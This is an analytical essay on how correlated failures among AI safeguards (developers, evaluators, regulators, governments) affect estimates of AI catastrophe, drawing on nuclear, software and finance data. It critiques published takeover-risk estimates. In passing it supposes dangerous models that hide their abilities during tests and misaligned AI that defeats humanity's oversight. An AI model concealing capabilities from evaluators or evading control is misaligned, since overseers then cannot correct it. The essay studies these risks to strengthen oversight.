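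The word "correlation" has more than one meaning. In an example from Ferson and colleagues, two events have probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22 and a correlation of 0.2. The probability that both occur is 0.101 under the ordinary definition of correlation, but 0.070 under another model whose parameter is also called a correlation. An assessor who takes a correlation from a published study should check which formula it belongs to.

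Correlation is still useful for comparing pairs of safeguards or checking whether a model fits the observations. But to estimate joint failure, the assessor also needs to specify what happens when three or four safeguards are under strain at once.

### When independence is acceptable

The two-state calculation also multiplies failure probabilities, but only within a given state. This is justified if the state includes every common cause and the safeguards don't otherwise influence one another. To check, the assessor can ask whether, within a given state, learning that the developer had failed would change the estimate of the regulator's probability of failure. If it would, the description of the state is incomplete.

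Suppose the two-state model leaves out a flaw in an AI monitoring tool that all four institutions use. In one in twenty ordinary cases, the flaw makes each safeguard fail with probability 0.9. In the other ordinary cases, each fails with probability 0.081, so the average for the ordinary state is still 0.122. The chance that all four fail in the ordinary state is now 0.05 × 0.9⁴ + 0.95 × 0.081⁴ = 0.033. The overall chance of joint failure becomes

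0.1 × 0.9⁴ + 0.9 × 0.033 = 0.095,

compared with 0.066 without the flaw. The ordinary state used to contribute almost nothing, but now contributes about a third of the total. An assessor who has described one frightening state in detail should therefore spend some time looking for hidden links in the state that seems safe.

In this example, missing a common cause matters less in the bad state than in the ordinary state. If every safeguard already fails with probability 0.9 in the bad state, perfect dependence would raise the chance that all four fail in that state only from 0.656 to 0.9, and the total from 0.066 to about 0.090. In the ordinary state, perfect dependence would raise that state's contribution to the total from 0.0002 to 0.11.

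If the regulator routinely copies the evaluator's conclusion, their failures remain linked even when the assessor holds the speed of the crisis, the degree of capture and the quality of the monitoring tools constant. For each state, the assessor can account for this by estimating how likely the regulator is to fail when the evaluator fails. Suppose both institutions have a failure probability of 0.122 in the ordinary state, but the regulator fails 70% of the time when the evaluator does. The chance that both fail is then 0.122 × 0.7 = 0.085, whereas multiplying their separate probabilities would give 0.015.

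Four possible common causes, each present or absent, give 16 states. It is usually enough to describe the few states in which several safeguards are likely to fail, and group the others. The assessor also needs a reason before treating the causes themselves as independent. For example, a dominant developer might both capture the regulator and restrict what evaluators see, so those two causes could tend to occur together.

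The states should also reflect the assessor's uncertainty. If it is unclear whether emergency powers work against AI systems at all, one state can represent a world where they do and another a world where they don't. Leaving this uncertainty out because it isn't a physical cause would repeat the mistake in the example of the two biased coins.

### Results for the four safeguards

All the figures in the table assume that a dangerous system already exists, so none of them is yet a probability of catastrophe.

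| Method | What the assessor supplies besides the separate probabilities | Chance that all four fail | Multiple of the independent product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent product | A reason to believe that nothing links the failures | 0.0016 | 1 |
| Fréchet bounds | Nothing | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 125 |
| Fréchet bounds, positive dependence | A reason to think each failure makes the next no less likely | 0.0016 to 0.2 | 1 to 125 |
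| Chain of conditional judgements | Three conditional failure probabilities | 0.034 | 21 |
| THERP, low dependence | A level for each link | 0.0028 | 1.7 |
| THERP, moderate dependence | A level for each link | 0.0062 | 3.9 |
| THERP, high dependence | A level for each link | 0.043 | 27 |
| Beta-factor model | The share of failures that strike all four (here 10%) | 0.021 | 13 |
| Beta-binomial model | The pairwise correlation (here 0.34) and the form of the model | 0.039 | 25 |
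| Explicit common cause | The probability of the bad state (here 0.1) and the failure probability in it (here 0.9) | 0.066 | 41 |

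## Choosing how much dependence to assume

The methods in the last table gave estimates from 0.0016 to 0.2 for the same four safeguards, and nearly all of that spread comes from how much dependence the assessor assumes. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate dependence, but other fields have records, and some of their figures can guide an estimate about institutions if the assessor knows what those figures measure.

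### Pumps and valves

American nuclear plants have spare pumps, valves and generators for many safety tasks, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a database of cases in which the spares failed together. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt 2022) gives estimates for these common-cause failures (CCFs) based on data from 2006 to 2020. The next update was due in 2026.

An event enters the database as a common-cause failure if it meets four criteria:

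- Two or more components in the same system at the same plant fail or degrade.
- They do so close enough together to put the system's task in doubt.
- A single cause lies behind all the failures, and it could have hit the rest of the group too.
- The cause isn't a breakdown of equipment outside the components' own boundary.

Analysts then count how many components each failure event disabled. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, define the alpha factor αₖ as the share of failure events that disable exactly k components in a group of m:

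αₖ = nₖ/(n₁ + … + nₘ),

where nₖ is the number of events that disabled k components.

Analysts start from generic alpha factors and then add data on the particular component. Under the generic figures for groups of four, about 9,795 of every 10,000 failure events disable one component, 136 disable two, 44 disable three and 25 disable all four. Those events cause about 10,300 component failures, of which 100 occur when the whole group fails. This share, about 1%, is β in the beta-factor model.

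That 1% share more than doubles the chance that all four safeguards fail, and it has a far larger effect when the equipment is reliable. If each of four pumps fails once in 1,000 demands, the chance that all four fail on the same demand is one in a trillion if the failures are independent, but about one in 100,000 with the 1% share.

Rates of joint failure vary a lot around the generic figure. When one of a pair of motor-driven pumps fails to start, the event disables both in about 1.1% of cases overall, but in 3.5% of cases where the cause is environmental, such as heat or debris. The generic figure for pairs also halved between updates, from about 4% in the 1991–2005 data to about 2% in the 1997–2015 data. Joint failures have become rare, falling from about 33 a year around 2000 to about three a year in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues warn that the estimates will get harder to make as the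 data run out.

The 2022 report also corrected a mistake that someone assessing institutions could easily repeat. For one kind of backup pump, the original estimate used 60 single failures and no joint ones, which made the pumps look nearly independent. But most of the plants in the data had only one such pump, so a joint failure there was impossible. Once the analysts removed those plants, only five plants remained, with no failures of either kind, and the estimate went back to the generic figure, which was 3.6 times higher. Similarly, data from a country with a regulator but no outside evaluator can't show how often the two fail together.

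I expect four institutions to be less independent than four pumps. The database leaves out failures caused by outside equipment, because engineers model those links separately. The 1% therefore covers only the dependence that remains after the known connections have been traced, in machines that plants test regularly. An assessor who has traced the links between institutions equally well could use 1% as a low value for the remaining dependence, but it would be far too low for an evaluator and a regulator who read the same report.

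### Programs by people who never spoke

One similarity between institutions and groups of programmers is that both often fail through mistakes of judgement. In N-version programming, a technique for critical software, several teams write the same program separately. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The technique depends on the teams rarely making the same mistake.

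Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

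Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst got more than 99% of the tests right. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 such tests. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far more than the 2.33 that Knight and Leveson needed to reject independence.

Some pairs of programs were much more closely linked than the total suggests. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from California failed all of those tests too, even though it failed fewer than one test in 1,000 overall.

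The students had found the same things hard. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson think the specification was clear and the mistakes were typical human misconceptions.

Knight and Leveson's experiment used short programs, mostly inexperienced programmers and a single problem. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) has since reported a similar result from AI coding agents given the same specification. Among the 48 programs that passed the entry test, at least two failed together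 on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake, across different AI models and programming languages.

Redundancy still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote of three failed 131 times. But if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the vote would have failed only about 0.3 times in a million. Extra institutions probably also help, but far less than they would if their failures were independent.

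Knight and Leveson found about ten times as many joint failures as independence predicts, but that ratio doesn't transfer to institutions. For example, two safeguards that each fail with probability 0.2 can fail together at most five times as often as independence predicts. The finding is still useful because keeping people apart didn't make their mistakes independent. An evaluator and a regulator that never talk to each other can likewise both miss a danger that is hard for anyone to see.

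Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability life-critical software needs, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to substitute for experiments. Institutions meant to prevent a catastrophe have the same problem, with far fewer trials to learn from.

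### Choosing different blind spots

The theory behind these results also suggests how to do better. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out a model that goes back to Eckhardt and Lee. Each case x has a difficulty for each safeguard, b(x) for the first and t(x) for the second, meaning the chance that the safeguard fails on that case. If the two failures are independent once the case is known, then

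P(both fail) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E is the average over all cases and Cov, the covariance, is positive if the cases that are hard for one safeguard tend to be hard for the other. The first term is the independent product, so the second is the error from assuming independence.

Littlewood and Miller pointed out in 1989 that the covariance can also be negative. If the two teams use methods with different weaknesses, the cases that are hard for one may be easy for the other, and the teams can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

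Suppose half of all dangerous models hide their abilities during tests and the other half have abilities that nobody thought to test for. An evaluator who questions the model misses 35% of the first kind and 5% of the second, or 20% overall. If a second evaluator also misses 20% overall and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a dangerous model is 0.2² = 4%. If the second evaluator uses the same method as the first, the chance is (0.35² + 0.05²)/2 = 6.25%. If the second evaluator instead examines the model's internal activity, and misses 5% of the first kind and 35% of the second, the chance is 0.35 × 0.05 = 1.75%.

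To justify a joint failure probability below the product of the two safeguards' individual probabilities, an assessor should be able to name the dangers that one safeguard handles poorly and the other handles well. This requires a real difference in method. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce the faults that make programs fail together. Ron and colleagues varied the AI model, the software around it and the programming language, and still found large groups of programs that failed on exactly the same tests. By analogy, a second evaluator running the same tests at a different institution would add little.

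### Errors shared by AI models

Several studies since 2025 have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes, which matters if the evaluator and the regulator both rely on AI tools. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

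Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy.

These agreement rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't give the conditional failure probability, which is how often the second model is wrong when the first is. They matter most for someone who compares two answers and trusts them if they match.

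Another experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring joint failure. They simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen AI model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the firms had chosen independently. A beta-factor model gives the same result if about 27% of each firm's rejections come from a cause that makes every firm reject. Some applicants presumably didn't suit the job, so part of that 27% is correct agreement rather than shared error.

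Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured joint failure directly. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five languages, discarded the programs that failed basic tests, and checked whether the rest failed on the same inputs. On average, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all five programs came from the same model, that share was 24%.

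The proportion of linked pairs rose to 72% on unusual inputs, such as the largest ones a problem allowed. This is a bad sign for emergencies, which are unusual by definition. Some of the link may reflect that certain tests are harder than others, but someone relying on two tools to catch a hard case would still face the risk that both miss it.

Contrary to the other two studies, Nogueira and colleagues found that their stronger models had more distinctive failures than their weaker ones. They used different tasks and measures, and their models, which included GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were well behind the best available in late 2026. I wouldn't assume that newer tools are more or less independent without testing the particular pair.

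*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecast errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations shouldn't go into a model of institutional failure, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular flaw. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in training.

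### What bankers assumed about mortgages

Before 2008, banks had far more data on loan defaults than anyone has on AI safeguards, yet some of them disastrously underestimated how likely loans were to default together. They sold securities backed by pools of mortgages and other loans. The junior securities took the first losses, so the senior ones lost money only if many loans in the pool defaulted together.

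In *The Economics of Structured Finance*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) explain the risk with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. A senior security backed by both bonds pays out unless both default. It has a 1% chance of failing if the defaults are independent and a 10% chance if they are perfectly correlated. By the correlation formula in the last section, a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance of failure to 1.9% (0.01 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.019). An investor who assumed zero correlation would have underestimated the risk by almost half, even with the right default probability for each bond.

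In the crisis, house prices fell across the United States at once, and many unconnected borrowers stopped paying for the same reason. Rating agencies cut securities from their top grade to junk, and banks wrote off hundreds of billions of dollars. Misjudged correlation wasn't the only possible cause of these losses, because many lenders had also underestimated how often individual borrowers would default. But the losses show that a record from good years can be a poor guide to dependence in bad ones. Defaults look mostly unrelated while house prices are rising, and institutions may look independent until something puts all of them under strain.

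The correlation values that bankers used can't be used for AI, but the history of mortgage lending is still relevant. Lenders had a long record of small, unrelated mistakes before many of them failed together. An assessor who has seen AI evaluators and regulators build a similar record over only several years shouldn't treat it as strong evidence that their large failures would be independent.

### Organisations in nuclear risk models

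A careless maintenance department can damage several safety systems at once, and nuclear engineers have tried to include this in their risk models. Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis (1994), in *Incorporating organizational factors into risk assessment through the analysis of work processes*, break routine work such as maintenance into tasks, including planning, doing and checking the job. They then identify which qualities of the organisation, such as communication or training, affect each task. A poor rating for these qualities raises the failure probabilities of all the components that the work touches, so those failures become linked.

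The method is close to what an assessor of AI safeguards needs, since it treats the state of an organisation as a common cause. Its numbers are weak because no dataset connects the three things experts have to judge: how well the plant communicates, how much communication matters for a task, and how much a bad rating should raise a failure probability.

The American common-cause database doesn't fill the gap, even though it has categories for causes such as inadequate maintenance and faulty procedures. Ma and colleagues report that these categories often don't match the shortcomings that regulators want to assess at a particular plant. They recommend estimates based on component type rather than cause, because cause-specific estimates are more uncertain. If nuclear engineers with decades of records can't reliably quantify the effect of poor management, an assessor of AI regulators should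 expect to be guessing too. The structure is still worth borrowing because it makes the guesses explicit.

### Asking experts about conditional failures

The numbers have to come from somebody's judgement, so how the assessor asks for them matters. The assessor should state the earlier failures as facts, ask what would explain them, and only then ask about the next safeguard.

For the cyberattack scenario, the assessor might say, "The developer released the model, and the evaluator approved it even though it could have blocked it. What happened?" Suppose an expert offers three explanations, gives each a probability, and estimates how likely the regulator is to fail under each. The last column gives the same estimate for the government.

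| Explanation for the first two failures | Probability | Regulator fails | Government fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crisis moved too fast for either | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Both relied on the same misleading report | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| They made unrelated mistakes | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The regulator's conditional failure probability is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.70. If the regulator fails, the probabilities of the three explanations change. A fast crisis rises from 0.40 to 0.38/0.70 = 0.54, the misleading report stays at 0.40, and unrelated mistakes fall from 0.20 to 0.06. The government's conditional failure probability is therefore about 0.54 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.15 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.40. Both results match the figures in the earlier chain of conditional judgements, but a critic can now see where they come from.

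Asking for explanations carries a risk, because people who explain how something could be true tend to become more confident that it is, according to Koehler's 1991 review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*. An expert who has just described a very fast attack may overlook less dramatic alternatives. The assessor should therefore always ask for at least one explanation under which the next safeguard would probably work, such as the one in the last row of the table.

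Experiments give some support to asking people directly for a correlation. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing Dependence*, compared six ways of asking people how strongly two quantities are related. The direct question was the most accurate, and people found it the easiest. Averaging the answers from several methods could improve accuracy further.

I would still ask for conditional probabilities, because pairwise correlations don't determine how often all four safeguards fail. But the experiments are a good reason to ask for pairwise correlations as well and to look into any large disagreement. The experiments used quantities that researchers could check, and it is unclear how well the results apply to institutions in a crisis that has never happened, where nobody can yet score an expert's answers.

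Knight and Leveson asked the programmers in their experiment which parts of the problem had been most difficult, and the answers were surprisingly similar. An assessor could likewise ask staff at the evaluator, the regulator and the emergency agency, separately, which dangers they would be most likely to miss. Matching answers would be evidence of positive dependence, and people may find this question easier than estimating a probability.

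### Using a range

None of this evidence justifies a single value for AI institutions, so an assessor should choose a low value and a high one, give a reason for each, and check which conclusions hold for both. The table does this for the four safeguards, with dependence measured as the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause that disables all four. The second column of results assumes, as in the first section, that a dangerous situation arises with probability 0.1. The last two columns show how much adding a fifth safeguard reduces joint failures.

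| Share from a common cause | Chance that all four fail | Chance of catastrophe | Reduction from a good fifth safeguard with the same weakness | Reduction from a mediocre fifth safeguard without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 0.00016 | 80% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.0035 | 0.00035 | 35% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.021 | 0.0021 | 4% | 50% |
| 30% | 0.060 | 0.0060 | Under 1% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.010 | About 0.1% | 50% |

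The good safeguard fails with probability 0.2, like the other four, and the mediocre one with probability 0.5.

I would use 1% to 50% unless there is specific evidence for a narrower range. The low end comes from nuclear components and applies only if somebody has looked hard for links and dealt with them. The 30% row is close to the figure from the hiring simulation, though that figure included some deserved rejections. The high end is a judgement for institutions that get most of their facts from one developer. It could be higher if they all act on one report, and the pollution auditors in Gujarat show that failures can be much more correlated among institutions than among nuclear components.

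Some conclusions hold across almost the whole range. The mediocre fifth safeguard is the better choice in every row except the first, and it overtakes the good one once the common cause accounts for about 0.5% of failures. A funder can therefore prefer a safeguard with a different weakness to another of the same kind without settling whether the true share is 10% or 40%.

The claim that the risk of catastrophe is below one in 1,000 holds only if the share is under about 4%. Anyone who makes that claim is assuming that the institutions are nearly as independent as nuclear components, and should have to defend that assumption. The claim that the risk is no more than one in 50 holds for any amount of dependence, because the probability of joint failure can't exceed 0.2. But it still depends on the 0.2 and the 0.1, which are invented and need ranges of their own.

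Which problem to fix first can depend on where in the range the share falls. At a share of 1%, halving each safeguard's own unrelated failures would reduce joint failures by about 41%, compared with 28% from making the common cause half as likely. At 10%, halving the unrelated failures would reduce joint failures by about 5%, compared with 47% from making the common cause half as likely. An assessor who can't narrow the range should report both results, and might next find out how many of the safeguards depend on the developer's report.

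## Judging a published estimate of AI catastrophe

A published estimate reflects its author's choice of how much dependence to assume between institutional failures. Authors often leave that choice unstated, so readers have to infer it from the numbers and the reasons behind them. Published estimates also usually list stages, such as a ban on research or the invention of better safety methods, rather than individual institutions, and the same regulator or developer may play a part in several stages.

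### The survival stories

The four-layer model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne is a good place to start because it uses the chain rule correctly. Cappelen and colleagues apply it to five imagined forecasters, who give these chances that each layer works if the earlier ones have failed:

| Forecaster | Technical limit | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
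| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0001 |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.216 |
| Cultural plateau fan (hopes for a ban) | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4788 |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6561 |

A reader can check a row by subtracting each chance from 1 and multiplying the results. For the alignment fan, this gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216.

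Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's figures unreasonable and conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. One of their arguments is that if there is at most an 80% chance that a technical limit or a ban prevents extremely powerful AI, there is at least a 20% chance that it gets built. Anyone who puts the total risk below 5% then has to believe that alignment or oversight would save humanity at least 75% of the time.

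The correlation between alignment failures and oversight failures affects how hard it is to reach a 75% chance that at least one of the two layers works. If each works half the time, independently of the other, the combined chance is exactly 75%. If oversight works only a quarter of the time when alignment has failed, alignment must work about 67% of the time to reach the same 75%.

Redoing the arithmetic also turns up two slips, neither of which damages the argument. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a chance of working between 0.05 and 0.25, and they put the resulting risk at roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be about 32%, since 0.75⁴ = 0.316. They also write that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival are 0.9999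 and 0.3439, a ratio of about three.

It is harder to check whether the inputs are conditional probabilities. Cappelen and colleagues compare the layers to four biased coins, each tossed only if the one before it landed tails. The comparison fits the formula, but a coin's bias doesn't change when another coin lands tails. A government's chance of catching a dangerous AI system may well be lower if it has already failed to ban one.

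They also describe the challenges facing the four layers as "structurally independent". The challenges are different, but two of them share a cause. Money and talent are pouring into AI, which makes a technical limit less likely, and a ban would need the whole world to give up benefits that every country wants. The more valuable AI looks, the more money it attracts and the harder it is to ban. A ban and oversight also both depend on governments that can find dangerous systems and act against their owners.

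The paper describes a link between layers. In one of its scenarios, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040.

We can add the shared institutions to the moderate optimist's calculation by supposing that governments are equally likely to be good or bad at dealing with AI. Suppose also that a ban and oversight each work with probability 0.8 if governments are good at it and 0.2 if they are bad. Each still works half the time on average, but the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.34, compared with the moderate optimist's 0.25. This raises the total chance of catastrophe from 6.25% to 8.5%.

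### Grossi's revisions

Grossi first raised the moderate optimist's total from 6.25% to 9.375% by making half of oversight's chance of success depend on aligned AI. He describes the change as "roughly a 33% increase", but it is a 50% increase. (The difference is 33% of the new figure.)

He then points out that a successful ban is also a crude way to control dangerous AI. He divides oversight's 0.5 chance of success equally between methods that need aligned AI, methods that amount to a ban, and everything else. If the ban and alignment have both failed, only the last share remains, so oversight succeeds with probability 0.5/3 = 0.167 and fails with probability 0.833. The overall estimate is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.833 = 10.4%.

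The equal shares come from the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities if there is no reason to prefer one. The problem is that the result depends on how someone lists the possibilities. Someone who listed ten kinds of oversight, only one of which could survive the earlier failures, would get 11.9%. However long the list, the total can't exceed 12.5%, the figure if oversight never worked after alignment had failed. Grossi's argument can therefore at most double the moderate optimist's figure.

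His numbers are also not quite consistent. He assumes that aligned AI would always provide successful oversight, and he gives alignment a probability of 0.5. Oversight through aligned AI must then also have a probability of 0.5, but he gives it 0.25. If the overall probability of successful oversight stays at 0.5, no probability is left for other kinds of oversight, and the total becomes 12.5%.

Cappelen and colleagues have a reasonable defence, because they asked how likely oversight was to succeed if alignment had already failed. Someone who has seriously imagined a world with extremely powerful, misaligned AI and still gives oversight an even chance has no need to correct that estimate. Grossi's objection succeeds against someone who wrote 0.5 only because they had no better idea. In a published reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer four other commentaries but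 not his, so they haven't said which kind of person they had in mind.

### Missing layers and missing dangers

Leonard Dung, in one of the commentaries they do answer, suggests that the list of layers is incomplete. For example, aligned AI systems might hold misaligned ones in check without much help from people. Adding another way to survive would lower the estimated risk of catastrophe, so Dung treats the estimate as an upper bound.

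Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle, but they doubt the overestimate is very large. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The friend might stay away for an unlisted reason, but that would be surprising. The comparison slightly favors their method, because we have all seen people skip parties but have no experience of humanity dealing with extremely powerful AI.

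The result is also an upper bound only if the listed inputs are right. An author can leave out a layer, which makes the total too high, and underestimate the links between the other layers, which makes it too low. Without knowing the size of each error, a reader can't tell whether the total is too high or too low.

Grossi shows how much a missing layer could matter. Adding one layer for all unknown ways to survive, with a 50% chance of working, lowers the 6.25% estimate to 3.125%. If that layer contains four separate ways, each with a 50% chance of working, the estimate falls to 0.39%. His calculation assumes that the four fail independently. If they always failed together, the estimate would stay at 3.125%.

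The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises a different objection, that one working layer might not be enough. The model suits decisive disasters, which happen abruptly. But AI could also weaken many institutions gradually until a shock brings them down, much as banks made the financial system fragile for years before a crisis. A technical limit on how powerful AI becomes wouldn't remove the danger from systems already in wide use.

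Cappelen and colleagues reply that their definitions cover this case. If weak AI systems could cause extinction over several centuries, those systems count as extremely powerful, and a technical limit hasn't saved humanity. This preserves the formula, but a technical limit now has to rule out slow harm as well as sudden harm, so it deserves a lower chance of success than a forecaster considering only sudden disasters would give it.

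The model's figures can't be compared directly with an estimate of human extinction by 2100, because they cover a different period and different outcomes. The survival stories cover a few thousand years. "Destruction" includes near-extinction and the loss of people's power to make meaningful choices, but excludes a future in which AI merely holds political control. The model also leaves out some disasters that AI could cause indirectly, such as a nuclear war between the United States and China over the AI race.

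### The multiple-stage fallacy

Anyone who lists enough stages and gives each a moderate probability can make almost any event look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the *multiple stage fallacy*. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Yudkowsky's division of it into three mistakes:

- People don't change their minds enough after supposing that the earlier stages have happened.
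- They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so some of the listed stages aren't necessary.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so a longer list gives a lower total.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online reference page, uses Donald Trump's 2016 campaign for the Republican nomination as its example. The forecaster Nate Silver had listed stages that Trump would have to pass to win. By late March, Trump had passed four of them and had two left. At 50% for each remaining stage, his chance of winning the nomination should have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

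Arbital accepts that a low initial estimate of Trump's chances may have been reasonable. The more likely mistake was assuming that a candidate who had survived four stages would still have no better than an even chance at each of the remaining two. Six stages at 50% give a total of one in 64. A forecaster could reach the same total by giving Trump an average of 38% for each of the first four stages and 75% for the last two combined. Poor conditional probabilities late in a chain are therefore a reason to recheck the total, but they don't prove it wrong.

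Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) has been criticized for breaking an AI takeover into six stages. Carlsmith accepts that this is a real concern, but replies that refusing to break a claim into parts can also mislead, by hiding how many things have to go wrong. He also restated his argument with fewer stages, both as things that would have to go wrong and as things that would have to go right. If an author's estimate changes a lot between such versions, it depends partly on how the stages were chosen rather than on the evidence. Carlsmith treated his own numbers as tentative and gave a range from 0.1% to 40%.

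Multiplication can also exaggerate danger. Harms imagines a forecaster who asks whether humanity will survive superintelligent AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. The forecaster knows nothing about 2093, so a 99% chance of survival seems modest for that year and every other. But multiplying the hundred answers gives 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which implies a 63% chance of destruction over the century.

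The yearly risks are dependent here too, since a world that has lived with superintelligent AI for 67 years has probably learned to do it safely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero every year and a 50% chance that it is 2% every year. The risk in the first year is still 1%, but the risk over the century is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) = 43%.

Adding the probabilities of separate routes to catastrophe can overstate the total risk. If there are ten routes with a 10% chance each, the sum is 100%. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 65% if the routes are independent, and 10% if all ten depend on exactly the same conditions. Positive dependence makes it more likely that every safeguard fails, but less likely that at least one of several dangers comes true. A reader therefore has to know which of these two probabilities is being estimated before deciding whether assuming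 independence makes the estimate too low or too high.

### The 2.6% estimate and the charge of double counting

In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The book, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Harms, who works at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote a long reply that sets out the five stages of the blogger's estimate.

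| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails | Chance that all so far fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 0.3 | 0.081 |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| They aren't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 0.8 | 0.026 |

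The blogger knows about the multiple-stage fallacy and denies committing it: "I'm explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages." Harms replies that saying so isn't enough and examines the reasons given for each number. The blogger is optimistic about better alignment methods partly because developers can direct a model's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour. But better methods are needed only if ordinary training has failed, and ordinary training already uses reinforcement learning, so the blogger has counted the same reason for optimism twice.

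A ban also appears twice, once as one reason why nobody might ever build superintelligent agents and once as the response the blogger expects after a near miss.

In his reply, Harms took "ordinary training" to mean only RLHF (training on people's ratings). A reader pointed out that the blogger probably meant current methods in general, and Harms conceded that much of his section on ordinary training might then fail. The charge of double counting still holds and may be stronger, because if the second stage covers all current methods, its failure rules out more of the methods that the third stage relies on.

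Harms also asks why ordinary training and better methods are separate stages. Giving each a 70% chance of working implies a 91% chance that at least one works, since 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. A 91% chance that somebody solves alignment in time, and that every developer that matters uses the solution, seems much bolder than two separate figures of 70%. Someone who would go no higher than 80% for the merged stage should put the total at 5.8%.

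A common cause gives a similar correction. Suppose the two 70% figures are general impressions, averaged over the possibilities that alignment is easy and that it is hard. There is a 60% chance that alignment is easy, in which case each approach works 90% of the time. If alignment is hard, each works 40% of the time. Both averages are still 70%, but the chance that both approaches fail is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.15, compared with 0.09 in the table. The total becomes 4.3%.

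If the probabilities for the last two stages are also general impressions, the figure rises further, to 11% when high dependence on the THERP scale is applied to each of the last three stages. With no information about how the stages are linked, the Fréchet bounds put the figure anywhere from 0 to 30%. These results don't prove the blogger's figure wrong, but they show how much it depends on whether the blogger really conditioned each stage's probability on the earlier stages.

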